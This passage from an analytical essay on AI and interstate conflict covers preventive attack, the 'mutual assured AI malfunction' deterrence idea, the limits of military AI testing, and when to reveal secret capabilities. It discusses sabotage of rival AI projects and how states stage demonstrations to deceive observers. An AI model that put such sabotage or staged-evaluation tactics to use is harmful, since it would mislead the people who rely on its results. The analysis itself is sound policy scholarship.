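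| Wait, certain that the new AI will work | 1 + 1.3 = 2.3 |
| Wait, certain that it will fail | 1 + 2.9 = 3.9 |
| Wait, unsure | 3.9 − 1.6r |

B attacks only if r, the probability it gives to A's AI working, is above 0.875. B would attack if it were certain that the AI would work, but a little doubt is enough to hold it back. Doubt can also push B towards war. B would have no reason to attack if it knew that A's programme had failed, but if secrecy leaves it thinking that r is 0.9, it attacks to stop an upgrade that would not have worked.

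These figures apply if, next year, A concedes as much as it can bear. If B instead expects A to concede only the minimum needed to avoid war, waiting is worth 2.9 − 1.6r, and B attacks if r is above 0.25.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. To fear this, a rival would have to believe that AI can give a state that much power, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would use it that way. If a rival put the chance of each at 70% and treated them as independent, it would put the chance of all three at about 34%. Patell and Guest conclude that realistic doubt about these conditions makes reassurance easier.

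They are less hopeful about a rival who is already certain. An aggressive government could promise restraint and then break its word once it had the AI, because the gains might far outweigh any damage to its reputation. A sincere promise may not reassure anyone either, since the government could change, or its aims could change as its power grew.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) examines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. It judges the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, and finds that a state would be more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The state already ahead may therefore be the more dangerous one.

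Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a state might not attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the programme, and the two leading AI states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. As AI improves, policymakers also become less likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

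Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons limit what an AI lead can achieve. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. A country that can still destroy some of its attacker's cities remains very dangerous to invade. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI would therefore lose less than B does in the example, and it would have less reason to attack early. Fearon's argument is weaker for small territories that neither side considers vital, such as the disputed island.

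Leaders may not share this view of nuclear deterrence. In another essay in the collection, Karl Mueller argues that their beliefs matter more than the real state of the technology. He adds that China's leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, expecting to copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private lab.

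### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the motive for preventive attack as a deterrent. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs, launch cyberattacks or bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI states already face this threat.

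In the island example, MAIM would let B destroy A's new AI without fighting a war for the island. If A expected that, it might not build the AI.

This works only if B knows which of A's projects are dangerous and how close they are to succeeding. Hendrycks and colleagues count watching rival projects, setting thresholds for escalation and keeping verification up to date among the problems that have no purely technical solution. They recommend that states agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, give outsiders some view into data centres, and build them far from cities.

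AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could observe enough of a rival's AI progress for deterrence to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are easiest to track, but new algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also be too fast to detect in time, or spread across too many labs to monitor. A state might mistakenly sabotage a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or miss a real breakthrough and act too late.

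MAIM also gives a state close to a breakthrough a reason to look further behind than it is, so that nobody sabotages it. In the secret-test case, by contrast, a weak A wanted to look strong to get a better offer. AI Frontiers expects states to use disinformation to hide their progress. A rival's claim to have made little progress would then be as hard to believe as a claim to have made a lot.

The two sides may not be equally well informed either. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that American labs probably can't stop China from tracking their technical progress. It adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have accurate reports about an American project and still not consider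 it a threat.

Other critics doubt the threat itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, instead of racing or restricting AI.

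For the risk of miscalculation, the most serious objection to MAIM seems to be that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Under MAIM, states must judge how close a rival is to a breakthrough instead of who would win a war, and that looks at least as hard.

### Could AI make rivals easier to read?

Governments also use AI to learn about each other, and better information on both sides could prevent some wars. In the earlier case of mutual optimism, A put its chance of winning at 0.7 and B put A's chance at 0.4, so no deal was acceptable to both. If AI-assisted intelligence moved each estimate halfway towards 0.55, A would demand at least 0.525 and B would concede up to 0.575, so they could settle.

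Kreps argues more broadly that the dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises. In this argument, governments could use AGI, once it exists, to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals could compare forecasts without sharing their secrets. Reaching AGI quickly might therefore be safer than a long wait.

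The argument depends on governments already being able to see a fair amount of each other's progress, and much of the dispute is about whether they can. Kreps also acknowledges that forecasting tools could spread the same false assumptions to everyone who uses them. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, considers speed itself a danger, because competing firms and countries cut corners on safety.

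Better information can also backfire if only one side gets it, as the secret test showed. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a different kind of model. Two states escalate a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each state has only an estimate of what winning is worth to it.

When both states' estimates become more accurate, disaster becomes less likely. A state that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, while a state that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The earlier concessions matter more because one concession is enough to end the confrontation. If the two states start out alike and only one gets slightly better information, peace still becomes more likely, but by about half as much as when both do. If they start out unequal, even a small improvement in one state's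 information can make peace less likely.

The model concerns what a state knows about its own stakes, so it applies only by analogy to intelligence about a rival's forces. But the unequal case seems closer to real rivalries, in which a state with better military AI may well have better AI for intelligence work too.

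## Why AI-enabled strength is hard to measure, even for its owner

In the secret-test case, country A tries its drones against one of country B's jammers and then knows whether its AI works. Real tests are seldom so conclusive. They show how a system performed under conditions the testers chose, but in a war the enemy chooses many of the conditions. After a good test, A may still know little more about its drones than B does, or wrongly believe that it knows whether its AI works.

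### What 95% accuracy is worth against decoys

Suppose A's drones carry a target recogniser, software that uses camera and radar data to tell landing ships from other vessels. On a test range with 30 landing ships and 30 fishing boats, it labels 95% of each correctly. On average it flags 28.5 landing ships and 1.5 fishing boats as targets, so if A fires 100 drones at flagged vessels, about 95 attack landing ships. If the drones attack in groups of five, none misses, and five hits sink a ship, A sinks about 19 landing ships.

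In the war, the fishing boats stay in port, and B sends its 30 ships alongside 120 decoy barges fitted with radar reflectors and heaters.

| Conditions | Ships flagged | Other vessels flagged | Shots at ships, out of 100 | Ships sunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test range | 28.5 | 1.5 | 95 | 19 |
| Decoys, recogniser still 95% accurate | 28.5 | 6 | 83 | 17 |
| Decoys fool the recogniser 60% of the time | 28.5 | 72 | 28 | 6 |
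| The same, and camouflage hides 30% of the ships | 21 | 72 | 23 | 5 |

In the second row, the recogniser is just as accurate as it was on the range, but A wastes 17 shots instead of 5 because there are four decoys for every ship. In the third row, B has built its decoys to look like ships, and A sinks fewer than a third as many ships as its test suggested.

A can measure how well the recogniser does on fishing boats, but it needs some of B's decoys to measure how often they will fool the recogniser. If A thinks this rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, it can predict only that between 19 and 83 of its 100 shots will target ships.

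### When the battlefield doesn't match the training data

Engineers train a recognition algorithm on labelled examples, and it becomes less reliable as new inputs look less like those examples. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz 2025), a report for the think tank CSIS, gives a hypothetical example of this problem, known as drift. An army trains an algorithm to find Russian camps in a forested region, using photographs of Russian exercises there. The photographs show bare winter trees and equipment parked in the open. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees are in leaf, and the Russians use good camouflage. Although its code is unchanged, the algorithm may now be too inaccurate to help with targeting.

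Businesses have dealt with drift for years. They measure how far new data have moved from the training data, and some replace their oldest data on a schedule. Kuntz wants the military to borrow these methods. But while a retailer sees its customers' behavior every day, an army may not see how its enemy behaves in war until the war has begun. An early-warning system for nuclear attack is the extreme case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that engineers would have to train it on simulated data, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from.

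An enemy also changes its behaviour on purpose. B can watch which decoys attract drones and build more of those. Kuntz mentions an army that starts moving its soldiers in school buses. Kuntz also describes a battlefield where both sides drive Russian tanks, so a recogniser can identify a tank correctly but assign it to the wrong side. Combining several kinds of sensor should help, since a barge that looks like a ship on radar may not give off the same heat as one. Kuntz expects systems trained on combined data to hold up better, but notes that nobody has yet shown this systematically.

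### How errors spread through a larger system

A recogniser usually sends its output to other software. Kuntz describes a "sensor and firing network" that would identify targets, allocate weapons to them and fire, perhaps across a whole theatre of war. No network of that size appears in the public literature. Israel's Iron Dome, a smaller example, reportedly stops about 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers, but enough missiles at once would overwhelm it.

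Suppose A launches all 600 of its drones, its allocation software spreads them evenly over the flagged vessels, and five hits still sink a ship.

- If B only jams, and throws off half the drones, each of 30 flagged vessels takes 10 hits. Every flagged ship sinks.
- If B only sends decoys, the recogniser flags about 100 vessels and each takes 6 hits. Every flagged ship still sinks.
- If B does both, each vessel takes 3 hits and no ship sinks.

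A's drones could pass a test against jamming and another against decoys, but fail when they face both at once. The number of such combinations grows quickly as A adds components and B adds countermeasures.

Software that drafts plans or predicts the enemy's next move is harder still to check. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, contrasts it with a machine that labels a vehicle as a tank. Someone can in principle go and look at the vehicle, and engineers can retrain the model if the label was wrong. The article argues that the usual grounds for trust, such as good data and past performance, help least when the output concerns the future.

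### Crews who trust it too much or too little

A might put a person in charge of approving each target. If that person rejected half the decoys and none of the ships, the share of shots aimed at ships would rise from 28 in 100 to 44 in 100. But people don't reliably catch a machine's mistakes. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those volunteers did worse than the ones without it. They missed events that the aid didn't point out, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

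Test results for target-recognition software depend on how much the crew trusts it at the time, as well as on the software itself. A crew may approve whatever it flags after watching it score 95% on the range, or reject good targets after seeing it fire on a friendly ship. Kuntz doubts that human supervision is meaningful when the network is complex and there is very little time.

### Updates and test setups

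Suppose A installs an update that raises the recogniser's score on the range from 95% to 97%. The new version relies more on radar outlines, so B's decoys now fool it 80% of the time instead of 60%, and shots at ships fall from 28 to 23. A's defence is now weaker despite the higher test score, and the drones look the same as before.

The same software can produce different test results depending on how testers run it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about general-purpose AI models rather than weapons, gives an example. Recent models can use more computing power to reason before they answer, and many tasks that are impossible at a low setting become possible at a high one. A test may therefore find a model incapable only because it allowed too little computing power. For a military, the strength of such a system would depend partly on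 how much computing power was available when the system was used.

### How the US military tests its systems

American weapons are tested first by the contractor and the developing programme, and then in operational tests, which are meant to show how they would perform in combat. Since 1983 an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has overseen operational testing of major weapons. Congress created it after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

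In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its director wrote that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". Testers fill the gaps with simulations, which they must keep checking against physical tests. The director also asked for sustained investment in ranges that can imitate enemy systems using AI. Surveys, the director noted, are often the only way to learn how tired or frustrated a system's operators become.

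A live test can differ greatly from a battle, as the Air Force's new combat drones show. These jets are built to fly alongside crewed fighters and can operate autonomously. One model fired a missile in July 2026 and another in November, both at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The Air Force can learn from such a shot whether the missile leaves the aircraft properly, but not how the software would cope with a pilot trying to deceive it. It had already awarded production contracts in June, and it plans to release only "limited details" of a larger exercise in December.

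Kuntz's main complaint is that the Pentagon can't predict how its algorithms will perform. A soldier needs to know whether a recogniser is accurate in today's battle. A commander or president needs to know whether it is robust, Kuntz's term for being accurate in a future battle that nobody can fully describe. People who run wargames need to model what an enemy would do to it. Some programmes have excellent measures of their own, but Kuntz found no sign of department-wide ones that could inform these decisions. Secret tools may exist, so this finding applies only to the public record. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* describes a similar shortage of proper benchmark studies for national security.

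Kuntz proposes that several senior commanders and the Pentagon's AI office compete to build the missing tools and test them in wargames over a few years. Until such tools exist, Kuntz would keep AI out of sensitive uses such as picking targets for a firing network.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He wrote that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery.

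A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, the audit showed that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. For about two months the staff had no access to the central store of test data. GAO warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

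Fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps, get the least scrutiny. As of February 2026, the office oversaw just 15 of about 110, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). AI software that changes every few months seems well suited to a fast track, though the figures don't show how many of these programmes use AI.

By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, including the one it had issued in March. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded their return. The watchdog group POGO has archived copies. The removal leaves outsiders with less information about the Pentagon's weapons, though it doesn't change what the Pentagon itself knows about them.

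### Why beliefs lag behind performance

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz describes a cycle of trust in which people trust AI too much, then too little, and then about as much as it deserves. He uses it to argue that AI is most dangerous when leaders are keen enough to deploy a system but its makers haven't yet fixed serious safety and reliability problems. Quick progress may let engineers fix those problems before the system does harm, while slow progress makes the military less likely to deploy it at all.

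Too little trust in a new technology also does harm. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature weapons when the American Civil War began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew. Horowitz cites research finding that the delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the Union army. A general who distrusted these rifles would have underestimated what an army equipped with them could do.

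Knowing more about AI should make people's beliefs about its performance more accurate, although a little knowledge may not be enough. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with low levels of knowledge and experience tended to be overconfident in AI. Officials' opinions seem to differ widely. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

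Horowitz argues that there is less reason to worry because militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and because the difficulty of validating AI has slowed its adoption in the American military. This argument was stronger before the cuts to DOT&E. Applying the cycle to software is also problematic because users learn how far to trust a system by working with it, and a major update can make much of that experience out of date. A force that updates its AI every few months might never reach the last stage.

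### Shared ignorance or misplaced certainty

Poor measurement doesn't always make war more likely. If A knows its test left much uncertain, and B is equally unsure, they can still reach a deal. The danger is greater when poor measurement leads to misplaced certainty, meaning more confidence in a belief about a capability or an enemy than the evidence justifies.

With the bargaining model's figures, A would settle for 0.45 of the prize if both sides thought the odds were even. If A instead takes its 95% score as proof that the AI works, it will demand at least 0.6. B would concede that much if it had to, but if B assumes that A is as unsure as B is, it will offer only 0.45, and A will refuse.

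The problem gets worse if B is certain too. How often B's decoys fool A's recogniser depends on both systems, and each side has only its own. A tests its recogniser against imitation decoys, and B tests its decoys against an imitation recogniser. Both tests can go well if both imitations are poor. The result is mutual optimism and no deal that both governments would accept, even though neither has lied or hidden a bad result.

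Less testing could make leaders more cautious or more confident. Leaders who know that nobody has tested a system against a capable enemy have a reason to be cautious. But a smaller test office finds fewer faults to report, and leaders who see no reported faults may conclude that there are none. Much depends on what leaders are told. "The recogniser is 95% accurate" and "between 19 and 83 shots in 100 will go for ships" can describe the same test, but a government that hears only the first is more likely to refuse a compromise.

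## Whether to reveal a secret capability, and how to demonstrate software

If country A's drones work, announcing it won't convince country B, and proving it may help B counter them.

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) studies this trade-off for clandestine capabilities, which are military capabilities that lose much of their value once the enemy knows how they work. For example, an enemy that learns of a hidden way into its missile software can close it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares a secret weapon to the one in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but fails to tell the Americans in time.

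### What A loses by showing its drones

In the secret-test case, A wins a war with probability 0.7 if its AI works and 0.4 if it doesn't, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B makes the only offer, so if A's AI works, A gets 0.6 whether it fights or settles, and gains nothing by convincing B that the AI works. Suppose instead that once B knows how strong A is, the two sides evenly split the 0.2 they save by not fighting. If A's AI works and A reveals this, A gets 0.7 in a settlement. If A keeps it secret, B offers too little and A fights, getting 0.6.

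If A's demonstration helps B improve its jammers a little, and A's chance of winning falls to 0.65, A settles for 0.65 and is still better off than if it had fought. If its chance falls to 0.5, A gets only 0.5 and would have done better to keep the capability secret and go to war. With these numbers, A reveals its strength only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than 0.1, which is what it would lose by going to war. The faster B can respond to what it sees, the more likely A is to prefer secrecy, even when secrecy means war.

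### When the United States revealed its secrets

Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long argue that revealing one can benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry, depending on whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how quickly its rival could fix the weakness that the capability exploits. A state should reveal a capability most readily when it has substitutes and its rival would respond slowly.

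Two cases from the 1980s illustrate the extremes of concealment and disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the United States had other ways to listen, changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

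The main case is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which Long described in International Security's podcast on *concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the Navy could track these submarines well. American officials thought this gave them a warning of major war that they could hardly get elsewhere, and they expected the Soviets to fix the problem quickly if they learned of it. So they kept the capability secret, until John Walker's spy ring in the Navy betrayed it. The Soviets then built missiles with a much longer range so that their submarines could stay close to home, protected by other forces.

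The Americans took years to recover some of what they had lost. By the 1980s they had also concluded that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, whatever they knew. Admirals began to speak publicly about submarine tracking, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

This is the best evidence for their argument, because the rivals and the task stayed the same while American secrecy changed along with American estimates of the Soviet response. But the Soviets already knew a good deal by the 1980s because of Walker, so the case can't show how a rival reacts to learning of something it never suspected. American hints had also started earlier. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) found that official statements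 since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to conclude that American forces would hunt these submarines. Those statements revealed an intention, however, while the later publicity concerned the Navy's ability to carry it out.

A state can sometimes escape the trade-off by showing what a weapon does and lying about how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft could evade radar, while apparently feeding them false technical details. French intelligence had obtained a dossier on what Soviet spies were looking for, which helped the Americans decide what false information to supply. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Green and Long think the deception may have strengthened deterrence, but part of the account comes from one of the deception's architects, who had an interest in its success.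 Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also favours revealing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical data. For example, a state could show that it can hit ships 100 miles away but hide how its sensors find them.

### Other states are watching too

Green and Long's two conditions concern one owner and one rival. In a response to their article, Allison and Herzog (2020, *Correspondence*) raise the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a capability to other states. Suppose A shows that cheap drones can find ships despite heavy jamming, and B would need years to respond. Under Green and Long's test, A has a good case for revealing the capability. But a third state could copy the idea within a year and use it against A's ships. Even without technical details, that state would know that the approach works and is worth its engineers' time.

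Green and Long's conditions account for part of this harm, since A loses less from a copy if it has other ways to defend the island, but they omit what a third state could do with the copy. Diffusion therefore strengthens the case for secrecy most where the capability is easy to imitate.

### Revealing a weapon to make a rival spend

Mahnken (2020) argues in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal a weapon to push a rival into expensive or useless responses, as well as to deter it. The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly in the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet Union was spending about 15% of its military budget on air defence, and American strategists expected a new low-flying bomber to keep it spending on defence instead of on forces that threatened the United States. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that American bombers had already forced the Soviets to spend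 the equivalent of more than $120 billion on strategic air defence. But he was defending the cost of those bombers, and the Soviet Union was so worried about its airspace that it might have spent much of the money anyway.

Mahnken proposes five criteria for deciding what to reveal: how much the capability matters to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how fast the rival could respond, how much effort the response would take, and how easily the owner could make its next move. The last criterion may favour revealing AI, because if A can replace its recognition software every month, it risks less by showing this month's version.

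Keeping a weapon secret can leave a military unprepared to use it. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that it had few chances to work out how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war with Prussia. Holmes warns that a secret weapon may perform badly if nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions. Secrecy can also distort a state's estimate of its own strength. Green and Long report that participants in classified wargames often have to trust that secret capabilities exist and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust".

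Mahnken also suggests hinting at weapons that don't exist, or showing off technological dead ends, to make a rival waste money. The Soviet Union did something similar with its bombers in 1955. But a rival that believes such a hint may overestimate how fast it is falling behind. In the earlier model of preventive war, that could lead it to attack. A rival that sees through the bluff will be less likely to believe a real demonstration later.

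### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, use a formal model of bargaining between two great powers to ask when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. They find three situations:

- A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of sending more forces, if its rival has underestimated it.
- A state facing an equally strong rival can use the weapon to make that rival reconsider a gamble.
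- A state whose forces have done badly in another war can use it to repair its reputation. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

They apply the model to a Chinese air and naval quarantine of Taiwan. If Chinese leaders were taking a large risk for domestic reasons, the United States could demonstrate a new technology and send fewer carriers and bombers, which would give Beijing time to reconsider.

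Long and Mahnken are more sceptical about revealing a capability during a crisis. Long points out that if the rival backs down but the two sides don't settle the dispute for good, the rival can fix its weaknesses and come back in two years. Mahnken doubts that a new weapon would outweigh the political pressures that caused the crisis. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, because Jensen and colleagues want more time for negotiation while Long wants a lasting gain. Long's objection seems stronger for software, since B might need only weeks to patch its jammers.

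In all three situations, the rival must also notice the demonstration and draw the intended conclusion. The second step is harder because strong and weak states both have reasons to show off their capabilities. If A unveils new drones during a crisis, B might conclude that A is stronger than it looked, or that A is worried about looking weak.

### What makes software harder to show

The appearance of military equipment can mislead observers. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships kept missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less dangerous. AI software has no visible parts, so when China parades new drones through Beijing, foreign analysts can measure the aircraft but not the software.

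Demonstrations are also easy to stage. In 1983 and 1984, the US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tried to hit a missile warhead in flight with an interceptor. The Government Accountability Office reported in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviets by blowing up the target if the interceptor narrowly missed. The early interceptors missed by too much for this to work, and the Army had dropped the plan before the successful fourth test. But it had also heated the target and turned it side-on, which made it easier to find. A developer can stage a software demonstration just by loading the targets' positions in advance, and outside observers would see no difference.

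A rival can respond to a software demonstration quickly too. Long contrasts the Soviet submarine fleet, which took years and a great deal of money to redesign, with a software flaw that someone may fix by changing a few lines of code. Some military AI is harder to counter, though. If A's drones recognise ships by their wakes, B can't patch the weakness, so A can reveal more with less risk.

Finally, A may not use the version it demonstrates. It could run its best model on a large computer ashore and put a smaller, weaker one in the drones. Or it could install an update after an honest demonstration. B therefore has to judge both how well one version performed on one day and how well A develops and checks its software.

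### Costly signals of strength and resolve

As Fearon's model showed, B has reason to believe A only if a weak A would lose too much by doing the same. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguishes between sunk costs, which a state bears whatever happens next, and tied hands, which hurt it only if it later backs down. Building a naval base near the island is a sunk cost. A president who publicly promises to defend the island has tied hands, because voters may punish a broken promise. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely because they can't easily retreat afterward.

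Both kinds of signal are better for showing resolve than for showing strength. If the two sides split the gains from peace, a strong A, whose AI works, gains 0.1 by convincing B of this, because it gets a settlement worth 0.7 instead of a war worth 0.6. A weak A gains 0.3 by passing for strong, because B would otherwise leave it only 0.4. A signal would therefore have to cost at least 0.3 to deter a weak A from bluffing, but a strong A would spend no more than 0.1. Spending alone can't prove that the drones work if the signal costs a strong and a weak A the same.

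A could tie its hands by sending home the marines who guard the island and relying on its drones. It would lose little if the drones work, but if they don't and B attacks, it would probably lose the island. B would learn that A's government probably trusts its drones, though a weak A might take the same risk in the hope that B never attacks. B still wouldn't know whether the trust was justified, because an overconfident government would send the marines home too.

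*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It counts public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It adds installment costs, which a state or company keeps incurring over time, for example by accounting for its use of AI chips, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can later offset, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret. The report is mainly about intentions, and its examples include Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its Claude model, which it treats as a signal of restraint. Such signals may reassure a rival that a developer is careful, but they reveal little about how its systems would perform in a war.

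### Six ways to demonstrate an AI system

To learn about the drones themselves, B needs evidence that would probably look different if they didn't work.

| Method | What it can prove | What it gives away | Could a weak state imitate it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military exercise | The system can do the task in conditions its owner chose | Tactics, and signals that a rival can record | Yes, by staging it |
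| Combat use | It worked against one enemy at one time | Tactics, recordings and sometimes wreckage | Only by exaggerating the results |
| Public contest | It beat other entrants under known rules | The general approach | Not the win, but the win may not carry over to war |
| Test by a third party | It passed tests the owner couldn't rig | Access to the system, for the tester | Hardly, if the tester is honest and chooses the conditions |
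| Published result | The method works, if others can reproduce it | The method, to everyone | No, if others can check it |
| Visible spending | The owner has money and takes the project seriously | Its priorities and the size of the programme | Yes, if it can afford to |

The more easily A could fake an exercise, the less it proves. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's AI works, and that a working system would pass the exercise nine times in ten. If a system that doesn't work would pass three times in ten, a success raises B's estimate to 75%. With some staging, such a system might pass six times in ten, and a success would raise the estimate only to 60%. In the original secret-test case, that is just enough to make the safe offer as good for B as the risky one. If staging let it pass as often as a working system, B would learn nothing from a success. B should therefore give more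 weight to who chose the targets and the jamming than to how impressive the exercise looks.

Combat is harder to fake, but the owner loses control over what the enemy learns. Mahnken notes that when a secret stealth helicopter crashed during the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the crash exposed its existence. Russian press reports claimed that Russian forces had obtained two American Tomahawk missiles fired in Syria and planned to use them to develop new jammers. A captured drone might give B a copy of the software, although A could encrypt the software or design the drone to erase it.

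A contest has fixed rules and often outside judges, but the rules can leave out what matters most in war. In the AlphaDogfight trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real pilot has.

A third party could in principle solve much of the problem between A and B. A would give a neutral laboratory its drone, B would provide its jammer, and the laboratory would report only whether the drone found its target. Neither side would learn how the other's equipment worked. But both would have to trust the laboratory with their secrets, and each would worry that the other had submitted an old version. A and B would also have to negotiate this arrangement, whereas A can hold an exercise by itself.

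Published results are sometimes the easiest to check. In July 2026, Anthropic described two attacks on cryptographic algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targeted a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe them openly. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup. A computer-checked proof can help confirm it, but an expert still has to check that the theorem describes the right problem. A military could offer equally good proof by publishing a working attack on an enemy's network, but it probably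 couldn't use the attack afterward.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In their joint statement on cryptography (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that a capability existed but not how it worked. The statement was not a military signal, because both companies are private, they threatened nobody, and they wanted people to fix the weaknesses. But it shows how much outsiders can learn from that kind of disclosure.

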